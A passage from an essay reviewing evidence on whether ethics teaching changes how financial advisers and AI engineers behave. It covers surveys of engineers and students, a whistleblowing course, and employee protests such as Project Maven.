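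Advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to quit firms where misconduct and penalties were rising, and their departures predicted scandals that were not yet public. Walsh puts the difference at 6.5% for firms that later had major scandals. This is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence of refusing, rather than just behaving well. The effect is small, though, and some advisers may have left to protect their own reputations.

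### Whether the results carry over to AI engineers

More ethics in an exam reduced misconduct among advisers. To conclude that more ethics in a computing degree will lead AI engineers to refuse or reshape harmful work, we have to assume that their work shares the features of advisers' work that made the teaching effective.

Advisers have to take the material seriously because they need a licence. Passing the exam is normally a prerequisite for a state licence, and a state may also require a background check, according to NASAA (2025), the association of state regulators that designs the exam. Candidates who fail therefore have a strong reason to study harder, and once they qualify they could lose their licence. Most AI engineers need no licence, so a student can skip an ungraded ethics module and still be hired to build a credit-scoring model.

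The exam also teaches written duties that regulators enforce. Its ethics questions centre on an adviser's fiduciary duty to put the investor's interests before their own, even when a product pays a high commission. A machine learning engineer whose model works badly for some patients has no comparable general duty to those patients. ACM's code states obligations to the public, but most employers do not require engineers to follow it, and McNamara and colleagues detected no effect from showing it to developers.

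Customers and future employers can look up an adviser's misconduct in BrokerCheck, a public database. In MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release on the study, Sutherland suggests that ethics training works partly by increasing the value of an adviser's reputation. That could also explain why the students inflated their quiz scores less only when their names were attached. AI engineers have no equivalent register, so the same training may affect them less, and researchers cannot repeat the adviser study on them.

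The greatest difference is that an adviser who avoids fraud is obeying the law and, at least officially, the employer, while an engineer who refuses to work on a lawful surveillance product is disobeying the employer with no rule to point to. Teaching that makes people better at keeping rules could make them less willing to refuse such work, if they come to treat whatever is lawful as acceptable. Reshaping a product is less confrontational, but an engineer must still persuade colleagues and managers, whereas an adviser can usually decide alone not to cheat a client. Employers' power over engineers is therefore a bigger obstacle than any the exam had to overcome.

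The meat experiments partly counter this objection, since students changed their behaviour without a licence, an enforceable duty or a public record. But they gave up almost nothing, and the vegetarian option was on the same menu. An engineer who refuses a project can lose a promotion or a job, and no regulator backs the decision. None of the three studies tested an unenforced choice that required a substantial sacrifice.

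The adviser result applies best to engineering work that is already forbidden, such as software that cheats an emissions test or a system that uses personal data illegally. In these cases, an engineer can cite a rule and may face legal consequences for breaking it. Early teaching could plausibly reduce such misconduct, particularly among new graduates at firms where misconduct is rare.

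## What engineers and job seekers do after they have been taught

Engineers have no public register of misconduct, so researchers mostly have to ask them what they have done. The most favourable answers come from *Learning to Prioritize the Public Good* (2024), for which the sociologist Erin Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli surveyed a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States. They asked the engineers whether and where they had been trained in their responsibility for public welfare, which includes people's health and safety.

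The survey covered over 500 engineers, according to *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges*, an article Cech also co-wrote for The Conversation. Engineers with formal training from their degree were 30% more likely than those without it to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action.

The absolute differences are smaller than these percentages. Over a quarter of the engineers had encountered a concerning ethical situation at work. About a third had received this training in their undergraduate engineering programme, Cech says in *Educating People-First Engineers*, a University of Michigan College of Engineering interview with both researchers. If 26% of all engineers had noticed an issue, and trained engineers were 30% more likely to notice one, then about 31% of trained engineers and 24% of the rest would have done so. Fewer presumably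 took action. If 10% of untrained engineers had acted, about 15% of trained ones would have.

Trained engineers probably acted more often partly because they noticed more issues. If both percentages describe all engineers, then among those who had noticed an issue, the trained were only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 divided by 1.30). Training would then be linked more strongly to noticing issues than to acting on them.

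The comparison also depends on engineers' memory of their training. Accredited engineering programmes have to cover professional and ethical responsibilities, yet nearly a third of the engineers recalled no training in public welfare from any source. Some of them must have forgotten a class they took. Those who remember their training probably already cared about the subject, and people who care are also more likely to notice problems and speak up. Engineers who have argued with a manager over a safety defect also have more reason to remember a lecture on safety.

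Training at work, in professional societies or in other parts of college had comparatively little connection with what engineers noticed or did. This counts against explaining the whole pattern by conscientious people remembering more training of every kind, because those forms should then show a similar link. Cech's explanation is that students learn early to value technical classes most, while employers have reasons to avoid training that would lead staff to question their work. That is plausible, but engineers may also remember workplace training more evenly because employers often make everyone take it.

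In an earlier study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech, Finelli and two colleagues gave 120 engineers a hypothetical dilemma, partly because memories of past dilemmas and past training can influence each other. Each engineer imagined discovering that a boss was falsifying data, for example about whether a phone camera recognised dark skin as accurately as light skin. Engineers who recalled training in ethical responsibilities agreed less than the others that the issue was irrelevant to their work, by about one point on a five-point scale. But they were about as likely as the others to say that reporting it would be outside their comfort zone. The engineers came from an online platform for paid tasks and were not representative of the profession, but here too training was linked more clearly to recognising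 a problem than to being ready to report it.

### Falling concern during the degree

An earlier study of engineering education as a whole had less hopeful results. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* (Cech, 2014) followed 326 students who entered engineering programmes at four American colleges in 2003. The students answered a survey every spring and again 18 months after graduation, according to *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), a Rice University press release. They rated how much professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology and the way people use machines mattered to a successful career. They also rated how important aims such as improving society and helping others were to them personally.

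The students' concern fell significantly over the degree and did not recover after they started work. Cech attributes this to a culture that treats social questions as irrelevant to "real" engineering. But all 326 were engineering students, so the fall could partly reflect growing older, or changes that students of any subject go through at college. More than half attended MIT, and all started their degrees long before the recent expansion of ethics teaching in computing.

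This does not contradict the 2024 survey, because ethics classes could have slowed a decline that the rest of the degree caused. Cech found that students who saw their programme as emphasising ethical and social issues later showed more concern on all four measures. For *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) asked 1,675 first-year students in the United States, the Netherlands and China three of Cech's questions. Students who had been taught ethics within other courses gave higher ratings on all three, while taking a general ethics or philosophy course was not associated with any difference. That fits Harvard's case for embedded modules. But American students also gave the highest ratings, and if they were more likely to have had such modules, some of the apparent benefit could be a difference between countries.

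### Students looking for work

A job search is often the first time computer science students have to weigh an ethical concern against something they want. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, 90 of them in their final year or just graduated. Nearly all came from programmes that require some ethics teaching. Of the universities with more than one respondent, 56% required a standalone course, and all but one of the others had compulsory modules.

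Respondents ranked six listed considerations by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. But an average rank doesn't show whether a concern would rule out an employer. Someone could choose between most jobs on pay and still refuse to work for an arms manufacturer.

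Among the final-year students and recent graduates, 65% had applied to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. The separate figures for Americans (76%) and Canadians (67%) are both higher, perhaps because some people skipped the question, so the true share may be slightly above 65%. Respondents also answered survey questions about five uses or effects of their labour, including military use and invasion of privacy. Those whose concerns conflicted with an application then saw examples of the company's conduct. Of these people, 55% said they were less likely to apply, but saying so did not commit them to anything.

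The most common explanation for not being more concerned, given by 18% of respondents, was moral disengagement. Moral disengagement means separating one's actions from one's moral standards, for instance by playing down the harm or passing responsibility to someone else. Others said someone else would do the job anyway. Among those who would not change their minds, about a fifth cited prestige and salary, another fifth or so said they needed to know more about the company or the role, and a similar share said such companies were impossible to avoid or gave another moral argument.

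When respondents discussed money, Canadians more often described a desperate need for work, and one respondent would "take internships from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Americans more often mentioned high pay or career progress. Some respondents saw no conflict, because they considered military work patriotic. If a student thinks about defence work and decides it is right, the ethics course has not necessarily failed.

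Abdalla and colleagues also conclude that respondents underestimated how much their peers cared. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% attributed strong concern to their field. The comparison may not show this, because respondents seem to have chosen the one view that best represented the field. A respondent who knew that 22% of the field was strongly concerned would still not choose strong concern, because it is not the typical view. The same problem affects the result on harm to mental health, where 26% had no concern and 43% attributed no concern to their field. Students may well underestimate each other's concern, which would discourage them from speaking up, but a better test would ask them to guess what percentage of their peers hold each view.

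The survey cannot show that ethics teaching failed, because it had no comparison group, and students who had not been taught ethics might have applied to the same five companies even more often. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers recruited through university emails and Reddit. Applying is also an early step, and a student can apply while still intending to ask hard questions at the interview or turn down the offer. Abdalla and colleagues note that students have already confronted recruiters from companies such as Facebook and Lockheed Martin.

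### Too little power, or too little attention

Many engineers recognise that their work can cause harm. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in which over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Sceptics of ethics teaching give two main reasons why people who recognise a harm still take part in it.

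Engineers may lack power more than knowledge. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents what ethical concerns they had as software engineers and what they could do about them. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Personal insecurity and their organisations' incentives held some back. Abdalla and colleagues summarise the concerns as typically less about a technology's design than about how others would use it, which engineers have less say over. For example, an engineer can fix a biased image classifier but usually can't choose which police forces buy it.

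If engineers lack the power to act on their concerns, a course that only improves their ability to recognize ethical problems could leave them unhappier and no more effective. Widder and colleagues want teaching and other interventions to help engineers build collective power. Their study shows that engineers often lack power, but it doesn't compare those who had ethics teaching with those who didn't, so it can't show that knowledge is useless. Knowing which regulator handles a complaint, for example, gives an engineer more power. Padiyath and colleagues' findings also fit the argument that power matters. People who had acted on concerns tended to think workplaces respond to them, though they may think so because their own actions succeeded.

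The other reason is psychological. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that people deceive themselves until they no longer see the moral side of a decision. Their theory has four mechanisms. One is euphemism. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* gives the example of people who say they "greased the wheels" when they have paid a bribe. Another is the slippery slope, where each small step seems acceptable because it differs so little from the last. People also misjudge what caused a harm, and so their own part in it, and their view of themselves limits what they can see.

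Tenbrunsel and Messick conclude that ethics training will have limited effect if it ignores self-deception. Suppose a team has to increase the time teenagers spend on an app. The engineers call this "improving retention" and test one small change after another. A year later the app is hard to put down, though nobody decided to make it so. An engineer on that team might get full marks for an essay on addictive design and never connect it with the weekly metrics meeting.

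The two arguments predict different reactions. Engineers who lack power should feel a conflict and keep quiet, whereas engineers whose ethical concerns have faded should feel little conflict. The job-search survey can't distinguish well between these explanations because it showed respondents the ethical issue before asking for a reaction, which doesn't happen in a metrics meeting. Respondents who then played down the harm may have been deceiving themselves or justifying a choice they felt unable to avoid.

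### Teaching engineers how to object

Educators reply that courses can teach more than how to recognize ethical problems. In *Training Watchdog Engineers*, Cech (2021) calls for training that prepares engineers to act on their responsibilities, and for employers and professional societies to give them opportunities to make collective statements or take collective action. Many students seem to lack even basic information. Cech and colleagues interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. When asked whether they felt equipped to respond to an unethical situation, one student replied, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?"

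Few ethics courses aim to build courage, confidence or commitment. Joseph Herkert, who has taught engineering ethics for more than 35 years, told Sukel in *How to Become an Ethical Engineer* that only 27% of the 26 ethics interventions in one evaluation had any of these as a learning goal.

*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (2025) describes a course that Cech and Finelli designed. It ran for two hours a week over seven weeks at the University of Michigan in autumn 2024. Students compared the ethics statements of companies such as Google and Palantir with a professional code, and discussed why organisations ignore warnings. Each then wrote an opinion article of about 750 words on an engineering problem, saying who should fix it and how. In the class on whistleblowing, they learned about legal protections and personal risks, and planned how they would report several examples of wrongdoing,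 whether to a supervisor, through a company hotline or to a regulator.

This course would have answered Lattman's complaint that the Harvard lecture left students unsure what to do when a manager asks for something harmful. But the evidence that it changes conduct is weak. Sixteen students took the course, all by choice, and there was no comparison group. Afterwards they worried more about how technology affects privacy and security, and every student reported progress in at least one of the course's aims. Some wrote that they now knew how to be a whistleblower, but nobody tested whether they could.

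Cech and Finelli suspect that students required to take the course would change more than volunteers, because the volunteers were already committed. It is just as possible that required students would change less, since a student who resents the class may learn nothing from it. The course also deals more with what an individual can do than with organising colleagues, so it only partly answers the objection about power.

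### Refusals and protests

Employees have sometimes gained power over their company's decisions by acting together. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 *The New York Times* reported that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. About a dozen later resigned over it. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

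The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The protest therefore supports the claim that employees can change an employer's decisions by acting together, but it also supports the job seekers' excuse that somebody else will do the work. Companies were competing hard for machine learning specialists at the time, and a graduate who has sent out a hundred applications has much less bargaining power.

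Microsoft employees partly succeeded in 2025, after campaigning for more than a year against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud services. Some interrupted company events, and in August a group of current and former employees occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of the protesters, but in September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith told staff that the company had opened its review after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. It is hard to tell how much the protests influenced the decision beyond the effect of the newspaper's report.

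On 28 July 2026, a larger group of more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November Amodei outlined legislation. The timing alone doesn't establish that the letter caused these steps.

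Nobody seems to have studied what ethics teaching the people in these cases had received. Harvard began its pilot only in 2017, so most of Google's engineers in 2018 must have graduated before the recent expansion of ethics teaching. That suggests that large numbers of engineers can object to a project without the newer kind of teaching, although some may have taken older standalone courses.

Even a full record of the protesters' education would not show whether ethics courses led them to protest. Suppose that 70% of those who signed the Maven letter had taken an ethics course. If 70% of the colleagues who did not sign had also taken one, there would be no sign that the course made a difference. If only 40% of them had, there would be a link, but perhaps because people who are inclined to protest also choose ethics courses. Famous cases are also a biased sample. Reporters write about a protest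 that thousands join, but seldom about an engineer who objects in a meeting and loses, or one who quietly persuades a team to drop a feature. If ethics teaching mostly leads to small changes like that last one, a list of famous refusals would miss nearly all of its effect.
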